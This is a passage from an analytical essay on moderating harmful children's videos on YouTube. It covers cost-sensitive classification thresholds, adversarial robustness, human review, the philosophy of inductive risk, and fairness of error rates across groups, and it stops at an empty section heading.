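These studies document uploaders imitating real children's videos by copying their characters, titles, tags and thumbnails. None of the studies looked for pixel changes computed to mislead a classifier, so they are not evidence for or against the use of such changes. An uploader would hardly need them against a classifier like the one Papadamou and colleagues built, because choosing a harmless thumbnail is much easier. The uploader also has no reason to stay close to an existing video and, like a spammer, can use anything that attracts the intended audience, in this case young viewers.

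Whether an imitation is an adversarial example depends partly on why someone made it. An uploader who puts a cheerful thumbnail on a violent cartoon to get it past YouTube's checks is attacking the classifier without changing the cartoon's true category. Another uploader may use Elsa only because children click on her, with no intention of fooling the classifier, even though it may make the same mistake.

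Some uploaders of disturbing videos may not have wanted young viewers. About 25 per cent of the channels with only suitable videos labelled their whole output "made for kids", compared with 3 per cent of the channels with a disturbing one. Gkolemi and colleagues suggest that the uploaders of disturbing videos either hoped to avoid scrutiny or were making videos for older people. The channels with disturbing videos also used more keywords related to games. The researchers regard such keywords as a way of appealing to children, but teenagers and adults search for games too.

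Papadamou and colleagues suspect that some uploaders manipulated their ratings, because disturbing videos had a higher share of likes than suitable ones. Older viewers who enjoyed a parody could have produced the same pattern. Accurate audience labels and better recommendations would solve most of the problem with such parodies, but would do much less against uploaders who lie about the intended audience.

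### Unsuitable advertisements on suitable videos

A platform can label every video correctly and still show a child an unsuitable advertisement. Liu and colleagues collected the advertisements that YouTube showed with 24,592 videos from 51 channels for children under six. They judged 454 of the 4,586 different advertisements (9.9 per cent) inappropriate, most commonly advertisements for games with physical violence. Over repeated loads of each video's page, 26.9 per cent of the videos showed at least one inappropriate advertisement.

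| Position of the advertisement | Different advertisements | Inappropriate | Videos that showed at least one inappropriate advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Played with the video | 3,517 | 4.5% | 5.5% |
| Beside the video | 1,069 | 27.5% | 22.7% |

Nearly all of the 294 inappropriate advertisements beside the videos were inappropriate only because of the websites they linked to. Of the 1,069 advertisements, just 3 looked unsuitable on the YouTube page itself, while 284 looked suitable but led to an unsuitable website. A filter that examines only the advertisement will miss those 284. The figure of 26.9 per cent includes websites that a child sees only after clicking, so 5.5 per cent is a better estimate of how many videos came with something unsuitable already in view. Small children do tap on pictures, though, so some may reach the websites too.

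Only one person labelled each advertisement, although two others checked samples and agreed with about 97 per cent of the labels. The group also used a program instead of observing what YouTube showed to real families. Liu and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Common Sense Media, an organisation that reviews media for families, which used videos that children aged up to eight had watched. It found inappropriate advertisements on 326 of 1,639 videos, or 20 per cent.

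### Machine-made videos for toddlers

Artificial intelligence has made children's videos much quicker to produce. Bloomberg's *YouTube Creators Find a New Consumer for AI Slop* (2025) describes how the creator Monique Hinton taught her more than one million followers to make such videos as a business. She asked ChatGPT for simple, repetitive song lyrics with nonsense words and gave the result to a video generator. Within minutes she had an animation of children, animals and shapes dancing among butterflies and balloons. "Slop" commonly means cheaply made AI-generated material that people publish in bulk. Fortune's *AI ‘slop’ is flooding YouTube Kids* (April 2026) reported on a letter about the problem from more than 200 organisations.

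Papadamou and colleagues would probably have labelled the output of Hinton's method suitable, since a song about clapping contains nothing frightening or sexual. Parents may still think it worthless, or bad for a child who watches hours of it. This disagreement, like the one over gray mail, is about what the label should mean.

The same tools can also produce unsuitable videos. If the number of uploads triples while the share of harmful videos and the error rates stay the same, three times as many harmful videos get through, and moderators have three times as many flagged videos to review. Comparing new uploads with videos that YouTube has already removed won't help much, because a generator can make each video different.

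NDTV's *153 Songs In 30 Days* (30 October 2026) reports that the Indian broadcaster's data team found hundreds of songs in Hindi, Bhojpuri and Punjabi describing sexual acts. NDTV says its test suggests that YouTube is struggling to keep explicit AI-generated music away from minors. The 153 songs in the headline can't be converted into an error rate without knowing how many songs YouTube offered in total. Minors also include teenagers, so the test is only indirect evidence about toddlers. The songs' languages may matter, because a check that counts rude words, as Papadamou and colleagues' classifier did for titles, misses rude words in languages that its word list doesn't cover.

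### What is known about harm

None of the three research groups measured what the videos or advertisements did to children. Papadamou and colleagues mention a risk to early development, and Liu and colleagues describe a huge risk to mental health, but both groups only counted content. View counts are not a substitute, because they don't show how old the viewers were. The evidence that unsuitable videos imitated children's programmes and stayed online for years is therefore much stronger than the evidence about how many children they harmed, or how badly.

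Liu and colleagues describe a mother who, in 2018, came across a clip encouraging self-harm that was shown with a children's video. A child who imitated such a clip could be seriously injured. The term "disturbing" covers both that clip and a mildly frightening cartoon that might cause nothing worse than a bad night. Estimating harm from a count of disturbing videos therefore requires knowing how severe the videos are and how long children watch them.

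Better evidence would be difficult to collect. Showing disturbing videos to toddlers would be unethical, so researchers would have to compare children who had already seen them with children who had not. Children who come across more unsuitable videos may also spend more time watching, or watch with less supervision, and either could account for a difference in sleep or behaviour. Papadamou and colleagues acknowledge that even the general effects of screen time remain in dispute. Outside researchers also have limited access to what children see. YouTube offered no way to collect videos automatically from YouTube Kids, its app for young children, so the group's figures exclude it.

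## Setting the threshold when errors have unequal costs

A platform has to decide which videos to withhold even though nobody knows exactly how much a disturbing video harms a small child. If it can judge how bad a false positive is compared with a false negative, a short formula converts that judgement into a threshold. The formula works only if the classifier's score is a real probability, and some people object to quantifying harm at all.

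### The cost rule

Suppose an item is harmful with probability p. If the classifier flags it, there is a chance of 1 − p that it was harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − p) · C_FP, where C_FP is the cost of a false positive. If the classifier lets it through, the expected cost is p · C_FN, where C_FN is the cost of a false negative. Flagging is the better choice when

(1 − p) · C_FP ≤ p · C_FN,

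which is the same as

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so the costs can be in any unit. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness as examples of costs other than money.

The ratios in the next two examples are assumed. If losing a genuine email is 10 times as bad as seeing a spam message, the filter should block an email only when the probability that it is spam is above 10/11, or about 0.91. If showing a child a harmful video is 50 times as bad as withholding a harmless one, the platform should withhold a video when the probability that it is harmful is above 1/51, or about 0.02. It should therefore withhold even a video that is 97 per cent likely to be harmless. Elkan gives a similar example of a bank that sensibly refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

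The bank's threshold also depends on the size of the payment. In Elkan's illustration, the bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one, because this annoys the customer. If it approves the payment, it earns 2 per cent of the amount when the payment is legitimate and loses the whole amount when it is fraudulent. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $50 payment if the probability of fraud is at least 23 per cent, and a $1,000 payment if the probability is at least 4 per cent. A video platform could likewise use a lower threshold for clips that seem to encourage self-harm than for mildly frightening cartoons, if its classifier could tell them apart.

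Correct decisions can also have costs, so the formula uses only the extra cost of each error. Kaivanto and Steel (2019), in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*, cite estimates from 1991 for testing children for lead poisoning. A missed case cost $6,159 and a correctly diagnosed one $4,361, so the error added $1,798. A false alarm cost $168 and a correct all-clear $63, a difference of $105. The threshold is therefore 105/(105 + 1,798), or 5.5 per cent. Using the full costs of the two errors would wrongly give 2.7 per cent.

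Judging a classifier by its accuracy assumes that both kinds of error are equally bad, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three conferences held in 2024, and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them. To see how accuracy can mislead, suppose a platform checks 10,000 videos and its scores are accurate probabilities.

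| Score | Videos | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9,000 | 9 | 8,991 |
| 0.05 | 800 | 40 | 760 |
| 0.4 | 150 | 60 | 90 |
| 0.96 | 50 | 48 | 2 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the platform withholds 2 harmless videos and shows 109 harmful ones, for an accuracy of 98.9 per cent. With a threshold of 0.02, it withholds 852 harmless videos and shows 9 harmful ones, and its accuracy falls to 91.4 per cent. But if each harmful video shown counts 50 times as much as each harmless one withheld, the weighted total of errors falls from 5,452 to 1,302.

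### How far an attacker must lower the score

The threshold also affects how hard the classifier is to fool. This is easiest to see in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). For the toy spam filter, the log-odds are the total before the filter converts it to a score. A score of 0.99 corresponds to log-odds of 4.6, the email threshold of 0.91 to 2.3, and the video threshold of 0.02 to −3.9. To get an item with a score of 0.99 past the classifier, an attacker has to lower its log-odds by about 2.3 in the email case and 8.5 in the video case. In the toy filter, each added "meeting" lowers the total by 1.5, so a drop of 2.3 takes two added words and a drop of 8.5 takes six.

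The threshold of 1/51 gives extra protection but also produces more false positives. Among videos that just reach it, about 50 are harmless for every harmful one.

Lowering the threshold may also give little protection if the classifier is fragile. If a neural network's log-odds change by 40 per unit of distance, altering the input by 0.06 lowers them by 2.3, and altering it by 0.21 lowers them by 8.5. Both alterations are smaller than the changes of 0.25 that Paiton and colleagues used to fool an ordinary network on almost every picture. A platform with such a network would have to make it more robust, because a lower threshold would hardly hinder an attacker.

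A low threshold also helps a different kind of attacker, who wants the platform to block somebody else's harmless video. If the video's score is 0.001, the attacker has to raise its log-odds by 3.0 to reach the threshold of 0.02, compared with 9.2 to reach 0.91. Some classifiers use information that outsiders can influence, such as the number of dislikes, so a rival could raise the score without access to the video.

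### When a score stops being a probability

The cost rule requires a calibrated score, meaning that 2 per cent of items scored 0.02 are harmful, 40 per cent of those scored 0.4, and so on. Flores and colleagues state this condition in their version of the rule. They also assume that the base rate is the same in use as in training.

The base rate often changes even if nobody attacks the classifier. Designers may collect extra examples of a rare category, as Papadamou and colleagues did when they built a labelled set in which 28.1 per cent of the videos were inappropriate. Suppose a classifier gives accurate probabilities for such a set, but only 1 per cent of the videos on the platform are inappropriate. Elkan gives a formula for correcting the scores, which amounts to multiplying the odds of harm by

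(new base rate / (1 − new base rate)) / (old base rate / (1 − old base rate)).

Here the multiplier is about 0.026, so a raw score of 0.5, or odds of 1 to 1, becomes a probability of 2.5 per cent. The threshold of 0.02 for the true probability corresponds to a raw score of about 0.44. If the platform skipped the correction and withheld every video with a raw score of at least 0.02, then among the videos that only just reached that score, it would withhold almost 1,900 harmless ones for each harmful one.

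Kaivanto and Steel show how much the best cut-off for a tuberculosis test can depend on the base rate. They assume the same test and the same error costs in two places. The best cut-off wrongly flags 1.6 per cent of healthy people where one person in 2,000 has the disease, and 78 per cent where one in 115 has it.

Elkan's correction assumes that harmful items look the same as they did in training and have only become rarer or more common. Attackers break this assumption by changing how harmful items look. Suppose 10,000 videos have a score of 0.01, and 100 of them are harmful, so the score is accurate. Uploaders then disguise 400 more harmful videos to get the same score. Now 500 of the 10,400 videos are harmful, or 4.8 per cent, which is well above the threshold of 0.02. The platform still shows them all because their score is 0.01.

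The platform could check a sample and then treat a score of 0.01 as a 4.8 per cent probability of harm. It would then withhold all 10,400 videos, including 9,900 harmless ones, and the uploaders could aim for a different score. A manipulated score therefore no longer gives the probability that the cost rule requires. It still reflects the classifier's assessment of the video, but the chance that the video is harmful now also depends on who uploaded it and what they know about the classifier.

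Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, find that the best threshold for a model with correct probabilities may be a poor one when the probabilities are wrong. They propose choosing the model and the threshold together to limit the largest possible regret, which is the loss compared with a decision-maker who knows the true probabilities. They study errors caused by simplified assumptions rather than by attackers, but planning for the worst case also suits attacks.

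### Sending doubtful items to reviewers

A platform can send some items to people, at a cost, instead of deciding every case automatically. The standard rule for choosing those items goes back to Chow's paper *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* explains that the classifier should leave an item undecided when the expected cost of deciding is higher than the cost of not deciding.

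Suppose again that withholding a harmless video costs 1 and showing a harmful one costs 50, and that a review costs 0.2 and always gives the right answer. If p is the probability that a video is harmful, showing it without review has an expected cost of 50p, which is at most 0.2 when p is 0.004 or less. Blocking it has an expected cost of 1 − p, which is at most 0.2 when p is 0.8 or more. The platform should therefore show videos with p up to 0.004, block those with p of 0.8 or more, and review the rest. If a review cost more than about 0.98, the platform should review nothing, because the expected cost of the better automatic decision is never higher than about 0.98, which it reaches when p is 1/51.

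In the example with 10,000 videos, the platform would review 950. The reviews would cost 190, the 9 harmful videos it showed would cost 450, and the 2 harmless ones it blocked would cost 2. The total is 642, about half the cost of using a single threshold of 0.02.

Real reviewers make mistakes, and the best cut-offs depend heavily on how often. If reviewers miss one harmful video in ten, the expected cost of a review rises from 0.2 to 0.2 + 5p, and the platform should block videos automatically from a probability of about 0.13 instead of 0.8. Reviewers' mistakes add more to the expected cost when a video is more likely to be harmful, so the platform should block the videos most likely to be harmful without review. The people who labelled videos for Papadamou and colleagues often disagreed, so assuming perfect reviewers would be unwise.

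Review also does little against adversarial examples that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence, because Chow's rule sends only uncertain cases to reviewers. If an uploader lowers a harmful video's score from 0.99 to 0.01, a reviewer will still see it, but if the uploader lowers it to 0.003, no reviewer will. Getting below 0.004 requires lowering the log-odds by 10.1 instead of 8.5, which adds little difficulty for a capable attacker if the network is fragile.

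*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best balance between errors and reviews when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each category. This can help when the classifier's errors follow a stable pattern. But an attacker who learns the new thresholds can still craft inputs that pass them.

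A platform can make harmful videos harder to hide by also reviewing a random sample of the videos it would normally allow. Reviewing 1 per cent of the 9,000 low-scoring videos in the example would cost only 18. The reviewers would probably find none of the 9 harmful ones. But if attackers had got another 900 harmful videos into that group, the sample would contain about 9 of them, enough to show that the scores could no longer be trusted.

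### Whether scientists should weigh errors

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) starts from the premise that scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so they have to decide whether it is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, people should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner concludes that scientists make value judgements as scientists, not just as citizens. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, where inductive risk is the risk of error in drawing a conclusion from limited evidence.

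In 2000 Heather Douglas extended the argument to earlier stages of research. *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* summarises her example, in which researchers expose rats to dioxins to find out whether these chemicals cause liver cancer. Pathologists must decide whether each tissue sample is cancerous, and some are borderline. If they call all the borderline samples cancerous, dioxins will look more dangerous and regulators may be too strict. If they call them all healthy, regulators may be too lenient. Values can therefore affect the data before anyone tests the hypothesis. They affect a classifier's training data in the same way when somebody labels a borderline cartoon.

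Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejects Rudner's premise. He argues that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses, rather than accept or reject them, and leave the decisions to others. For example, the hypothesis that a polio vaccine contains no active virus does not specify whether the vaccine is for children or for pet monkeys, and the same probability might justify vaccinating the monkeys but not the children. Nobody can determine the costs of a mistake until the action is specified.

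Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who states that a hypothesis has a probability of 0.95 accepts a second hypothesis, that the first has that probability. Jeffrey denied that stating a probability is the same as accepting a hypothesis about it. Douglas objected that scientists would then need a probability for that probability, another for the new one, and so on forever. *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* answers that the series soon ends in practice. In the rat experiment, it would end with an estimate of how likely it is that the pathologists read the samples correctly.

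Isaac Levi raised a different objection to Rudner's argument. He agreed that scientists accept hypotheses but distinguished deciding what to believe from deciding how to act. He argued that only decisions about action require judgements about practical harm. Someone who seeks only the truth can demand strong evidence out of caution and suspend judgement if the evidence is too weak. *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* illustrates the distinction with the discovery of the Higgs boson, where physicists had to decide whether the particle existed, not what to do about it.

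### Which replies work for classifiers

Levi's distinction does not help the designer of a filter, because flagging an item is an action. A message ends up in the inbox or the spam folder. Suspending judgement is not neutral either, since a platform must show or hide a video while it awaits review. A researcher can believe that a network has a certain robust accuracy without deciding whether anyone should use it, but anyone who deploys it has to weigh its errors.

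Jeffrey's proposal works better, because a developer can supply probabilities and let other people choose the thresholds. The parents of a nervous four-year-old could then choose a lower threshold than the parents of a confident ten-year-old, just as Jeffrey's doctor might demand more certainty than a vet. *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* recommends a similar approach to earthquake warnings, taken from the philosopher Gerhard Schurz. If seismologists put the chance of a strong earthquake at 5 per cent, they can tell residents to leave if the residents think staying through an earthquake would be at least 20 times as bad as leaving for nothing, which is almost the same as the cost rule's figure of 19.

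Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, argues that machine learning does not fit Jeffrey's division of labour, because the costs of errors already enter during training. In cost-sensitive training, the designer specifies a cost for each kind of error, and the learning algorithm looks for weights that minimise the total cost. A bank that mainly fears bad loans will therefore get a different model from one that mainly fears turning away good customers, even if both use the same data. Karaca accepts that measuring how well a finished model fits the test data requires no social values, though deciding whether the fit is good enough for a particular use does.

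Karaca's argument shows that costs often enter training, but not that they must. For the standard methods he examined, Elkan recommends training on the data as they are, estimating probabilities, and applying the costs only afterwards. This puts Jeffrey's division of labour into practice. It works perfectly if every probability is right, because every user can then apply their own costs to the same probabilities.

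A real model, however, gets some probabilities wrong, and the designer's choice of training loss affects which ones. Flores and colleagues explain that the logarithmic loss, the usual choice for neural networks, is equivalent to averaging the cost of errors over all thresholds c, with a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)). Errors that matter at a threshold of 0.02 thus count about 13 times as much as those that matter at 0.5. The squared error gives every threshold the same weight. A designer who uses either loss gives some errors more importance than others, perhaps unintentionally.

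Labels are a bigger problem for Jeffrey's reply, because somebody has to decide what counts as harmful before a developer can estimate the probability that a video is harmful. *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* suggests that the pathologists could calculate their result twice, once with all the borderline cases on one side and once with them all on the other. A developer could do the same and report that a video's probability of being harmful is between 0.01 and 0.05, depending on the definition. This would be honest and would leave the choice to the user, but few parents would want to decide what counts as harmful before every video.

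The developer also decides how much accuracy on unaltered pictures to give up for robustness to attacks, and users cannot undo that decision by moving the threshold later. Jeffrey's reply therefore succeeds for the threshold, which the developer can leave to others, but not for the labels or the perturbation budget, which the developer must choose before there is any probability to report.

### Harms that should have no price

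A ratio of 50 means that exposing a child to one harmful video is considered as bad as withholding 50 harmless ones. Many people would reject any such comparison. They might say that no amount of entertainment justifies certain harms to children, such as injury after watching a clip that encourages self-harm.

Taken literally, this would make C_FN infinite and the threshold zero. The platform would have to withhold every video that had any chance of being harmful, and no classifier can reduce that chance to zero. A platform that shows anything therefore accepts some risk, and its threshold implies the largest number of harmless videos it will withhold to block one harmful one. For a threshold t on the probability of harm, that number is (1 − t)/t, which is 1 at a threshold of 0.5 and 999 at 0.001. In the example with 10,000 videos, keeping the last 9 harmful videos from children would require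 withholding 8,991 harmless ones, or 999 for each. A platform that decides against this has implicitly set its limit below 999.

Dominitz and Manski cite an American guideline that recommends considering preventive medication for women whose estimated five-year risk of invasive breast cancer is above 1.66 per cent. By the same formula, this threshold implies that failing to medicate a woman who will develop cancer is about 59 times as bad as medicating a woman who will not.

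Kaivanto and Steel describe an implied rate as the values that would justify a threshold, which may differ from the values that led people to choose it. Calculating the rate may also require knowing how common each kind of case is, as well as the threshold. Many scientists accept a 5 per cent chance of rejecting a null hypothesis, the assumption that there is no effect, when it is true. For one fairly accurate test that Kaivanto and Steel analyse, this limit is best if both errors are equally bad and true null hypotheses outnumber false ones by 3.63 to 1. If the ratio is 363 to 1, the same limit is best only if missing a real effect is 100 times as bad as a false alarm.

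People who object to trading one harm against another can accept all this and still resist the conclusion, because they can distinguish a risk of harm from a certain harm. A parent who drives a child to a birthday party accepts a tiny risk of a crash, but would not accept a certain injury in return for any number of parties. A company that runs a platform may not be in the same position. A 1 in 10,000 risk of harm may be negligible for one child watching on one afternoon, but over 10 million such viewings it means about 1,000 cases of harm. The company can be almost certain that some children will be harmed, although it cannot know which ones. People who think this near-certainty matters will hold the company to a stricter standard than the parent.

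What the platform gains by accepting the risk also matters. A lower threshold might deprive other children of songs they enjoy, and it might reduce the company's advertising revenue. The cost rule works whichever of these losses C_FP includes, so someone who thinks a company should never expose children to danger for the sake of revenue can leave revenue out and still count the songs. A single cost ratio can also hide differences between people. Flores and colleagues give the example of prostate cancer screening, where a missed cancer can kill and needless treatment can cause erectile dysfunction. Patients weigh these outcomes differently, and parents may differ just as much about frightening cartoons.

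Every threshold implies a rate, so a platform can't show videos without making some trade, but that doesn't make every rate acceptable. A platform could offer small children only programmes that human reviewers have watched in full. Reviewers would still occasionally miss something, and children would have far fewer videos to choose from, but the implied rate would be much more protective. The platform could also set a limit, such as one harmful video per 1,000 shown, and withhold as few harmless videos as possible while staying within it. A limit also implies a rate, but people may find it easier to agree on the limit than on the rate.

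They may not need to agree on an exact ratio. If reasonable people put it anywhere between 20 and 200, their thresholds range from 0.048 to 0.005. None of the 10,000 videos in the example has a score in that range, so they would all withhold the same 1,000 videos. Flores and colleagues recommend a similar approach to comparing classifiers: averaging the loss from their errors over a plausible range of thresholds instead of using a single one. If many videos do fall within the range, the disagreement affects which ones are withheld, and somebody has to choose a ratio. Rudner thought that scientists who make such choices unconsciously leave part of their method "scientifically out of control". If a platform publishes its ratio, parents and uploaders at least have a specific number to dispute.

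## Who bears the errors and who is responsible for them

A published cost ratio shows how many errors of each kind a platform will accept, but not who suffers them. The same number of errors can be spread across many people or concentrated on one. If a filter lets 100 harmful videos through, they might reach 100 children once each or one child 100 times. If it also blocks 100 harmless videos, 100 creators might lose one video each, or a single creator might lose all 100 and go out of business.

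### Groups with narrower margins

Two groups can have the same clean accuracy and very different exposure to attack. Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, illustrate this with an invented classifier that labels every point correctly. An attacker who can move each point by up to a fixed distance can push 70 per cent of one group across the decision boundary but only 30 per cent of the other, whose points mostly lie farther from it. A second classifier also labels every point correctly but exposes 30 per cent of each group, so comparing clean accuracy alone would show no difference between the two classifiers.

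The researchers then estimated margins in networks that predict a person's age from a photograph, a task they consider flawed. In every network, pictures of Black people and of people aged 40 to 60 tended to be less robust, and pictures of Asian people and of children under 15 tended to be more robust. For some other age groups, the direction of the difference varied between networks. The estimates are rough. On a simple classifier whose exact margins the researchers could calculate, attacks correctly showed whether a group was more or less robust than the rest in 125 of 151 cases, and randomised smoothing did so in 101.

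Some attacks succeed at almost the same rate across groups. *FIDA* (2026) describes one on face-analysis networks that succeeded between 99.08 and 99.74 per cent of the time across four racial groups. This is weak evidence that the groups' margins are equal, because an attack that nearly always works would have similar success rates even if the margins differed.

Adversarial training usually lowers a network's overall accuracy on unaltered pictures, and the drop is uneven. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained the same network design on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial training. The table shows the percentage of pictures each network got wrong, with attacks limited to 8 brightness steps.

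| | Cat | Dog | Car | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures, ordinary training | 11.3 | 10.0 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| Unaltered pictures, adversarial training | 34.8 | 26.9 | 6.1 | 6.4 |
| Attacked pictures, ordinary training | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Attacked pictures, adversarial training | 82.7 | 66.4 | 34.3 | 40.8 |

Adversarial training is easier to justify for cars than for cats. If all errors are equally bad, it reduces total errors on car pictures once attackers alter more than about 6 per cent of them, but on cat pictures only once they alter more than about 58 per cent.

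Xu and colleagues say that ordinary training causes no such disparity, but that depends on the measure. The ordinary and adversarially trained networks both made about six times as many errors on unaltered images of cats as on those of cars. Adversarial training widened the gap in error rates from 9.5 to 28.7 percentage points, and the gap matters more to whoever suffers the extra errors. Equal error rates are not enough as a goal, because under attack the ordinary network had equal rates for cats and cars only by misclassifying all of them.

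The group explains the effect with two categories, one more varied than the other. Suppose each input is a single number. The easy category is centred on −2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the hard category on 2 with a standard deviation of 2. The boundary that makes the fewest errors is at −0.34, where it misclassifies 4.8 per cent of easy inputs and 12.1 per cent of hard ones. An attacker who can shift every input by 1 effectively moves the centres to −1 and 1. The best boundary is then at 0.24, closer to the hard category's centre. On unaltered inputs, this boundary misclassifies only 1.3 per cent of easy inputs but 18.9 per cent of hard ones. If harmful videos vary more than nursery rhymes, adversarial training could make a video filter miss more harmful videos when nobody is attacking it.

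Xu and colleagues propose limiting how far any category's errors may exceed the average and giving extra weight in training to categories over the limit. A designer first has to know which categories those are. In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) estimated a guaranteed margin for each category in 22 robust networks. Cats had the lowest margin in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 networks and dogs in the other four, which suggests that the pictures are part of the cause. In two of the five ImageNet networks, at least one category had a guaranteed margin of zero, although the average was well above zero.

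Shah and colleagues also conclude that more robust networks tend to be less equal. The gap between the strongest and weakest categories was 0.43 in their most unequal CIFAR-10 network and 0.11 in their most equal one. But the first network also had a much larger average margin, and it is the more equal of the two on a measure of relative inequality that they adapted from economics. Both networks have a robust accuracy of about 73 per cent under standard attacks. The apparent conflict between robustness and equality may therefore come partly from how the group measured them.

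Evidence about filters for abusive comments is harder to interpret. Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, report that attacks reduced the accuracy of four classifiers to almost zero, but they measured this on texts for which the attack had already succeeded, between 33 and 69 per cent of those they tried. They then switched off two of the components that the attacks exploited. In one classifier, this raised accuracy by 90 percentage points on comments mentioning Hindus but by 50 points on comments mentioning Black people. The repair therefore helped some groups more than others, but this does not show that attackers had found any group easier to target. Some groups also had very few examples.

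### Unequal error rates and fairness

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that equality of false positive rates does not measure fairness. By this argument, a filter is not unfair merely because it wrongly flags one group's harmless videos more often than another's, though many people would call it unfair.

Suppose a platform checks 1,000 videos in each of two languages. Its scores are accurate probabilities, and it withholds every video that scores at least 0.2.

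| | Videos scored 0.5 | Videos scored 0.1 | Harmless videos | Harmless videos withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First language | 100 | 900 | 860 | 50 (6%) |
| Second language | 500 | 500 | 700 | 250 (36%) |

The false positive rate is six times as high for the second language, even though the platform treats videos with the same score alike. The rates differ because more of the second language's videos have high scores. In Long's own example, which concerns grades in two sections of a course, a student has no reason to prefer the section with the lower false positive rate, because moving there would not change how the grader treats that student's work. Likewise, the creator of a video scored 0.5 would gain nothing if the other videos in the same language were safer.

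Equalising the rates could also do harm. To bring the second language's rate down to 6 per cent, the platform would have to release about 209 harmless videos along with about 209 harmful ones that it cannot distinguish from them. Children who watch videos in that language would bear the harm. The platform could instead withhold more harmless videos in the first language, but that would help nobody.

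The best reply to Long, although not a direct one, is Hellman's *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). Hellman discusses COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a person will commit another crime. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. The company behind COMPAS answered that a given score meant the same risk for both groups. When the groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect program can't normally satisfy both standards.

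Hellman thinks the company's standard concerns what a court should believe, while fairness concerns what a court should do. A community that would rather free ten guilty people than convict one innocent person should apply that ratio to everyone, so Hellman compares the ratio of false positives to false negatives across groups. But Hellman concedes that this ratio also depends on the amount of evidence against the members of each group, so unequal ratios don't prove that a court weighs errors differently.

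They do give a reason to investigate. Arrest records may reflect where the police patrol as well as who commits crimes. Even accurate data can perpetuate an old injustice, as when a parole board keeps people in prison longer because childhood abuse has made them more likely to reoffend. In the example of the two languages, the platform should check who labelled the training videos. If the annotators did not speak the second language and marked harmless jokes as threats, a score of 0.5 for a video in that language may correspond to a risk of 0.2, and the platform only appeared to treat the two languages equally.

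Long also accepts that a difference in false positive rates can matter indirectly, so the two positions are close. Such a difference is a useful warning sign, but equalizing the rates is not a suitable goal. Many developers still treat the rates as more than a warning sign, and *Algorithmic Fairness with Monotone Likelihood Ratios* (2025) notes that practitioners commonly use them to detect bias despite the criticism.

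False positive rates can differ between groups even if every predicted probability is correct, because harmful items are more common in one group. Unequal robustness can instead come from where the designer places the boundary. In a hypothetical classifier described by Nanda and colleagues, the designer could remove the inequality by moving the boundary, without losing accuracy. A designer who knows of such a boundary and doesn't use it leaves one group more exposed to attack for no benefit.

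### Creators who say YouTube penalised them wrongly

In 2026 YouTube acted against mass-produced AI videos, and some creators say that it punished the wrong people. *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the platform closed 16 channels in January with a combined 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views. YouTube also tested a survey that asked viewers to rate videos as AI slop on a five-point scale. Creators who never appear on camera complained that the platform's systems penalised them even though their videos were made entirely by people. They are in a similar position to honest senders who write like spammers, because mass-produced videos often show no face, but a missing face does not prove that a video was mass-produced.

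In July YouTube described three kinds of content that can stop a channel from getting paid: repetitive, low-quality videos, emotionally manipulative videos, and videos in which AI-generated characters discuss sensitive subjects (TechNews, *YouTube 嚴打「內容農場」！鎖定 AI 公式化與情緒操弄影片，收緊營利規則*, 2026). The rules apply to channels that upload such videos in bulk. YouTube called this a clarification rather than a change (Southern, *YouTube Explains What Can Stop A Channel Getting Paid*, 2026), and AI-generated videos remain allowed under certain conditions (McClure, *YouTube explains its AI slop policy*, 2026). "Low quality" and "manipulative" are matters of judgement, so some complaints, like disputes over gray mail, will be about what the rule should mean.

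Graham and Janis (2026), in *Why is YouTube demonetizing so many cop watchers?*, report that people who film the police, on channels with thousands to more than a million subscribers, suddenly lost their advertising income. The timing does not show that YouTube's rules on mass-produced videos were the cause, and a creator's complaint does not show that YouTube made a mistake. If YouTube did make a mistake, creators lose income, and the public learns less about the police when creators can no longer afford to film them.

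Appeals provide some evidence of mistakes but not an error rate. The clearest figures are for removed videos rather than lost payments. YouTube reported in August 2020 that it had relied more on automated removal during the pandemic and had accepted lower accuracy on subjects such as child safety. It removed about 11.4 million videos in the second quarter of that year. Uploaders appealed against fewer than 3 per cent of the removals, and about half of the appeals succeeded, compared with a quarter in the first three months of the year.

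Successful appeals therefore reversed at most about 1.5 per cent of removals. If everyone with a good case had appealed and the reviewers had always been right, that would also be the share of removals that were mistakes. If the appealed videos were typical, about half of all removals would have been mistakes. Neither assumption is plausible. People appeal more readily when they believe they are right, but a hobbyist with a good case may not bother, and someone who depends on the income may appeal even with a weak one. YouTube could get a much better estimate by having reviewers check a random sample of all removals.

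### Whether the attacker's intent excuses the platform

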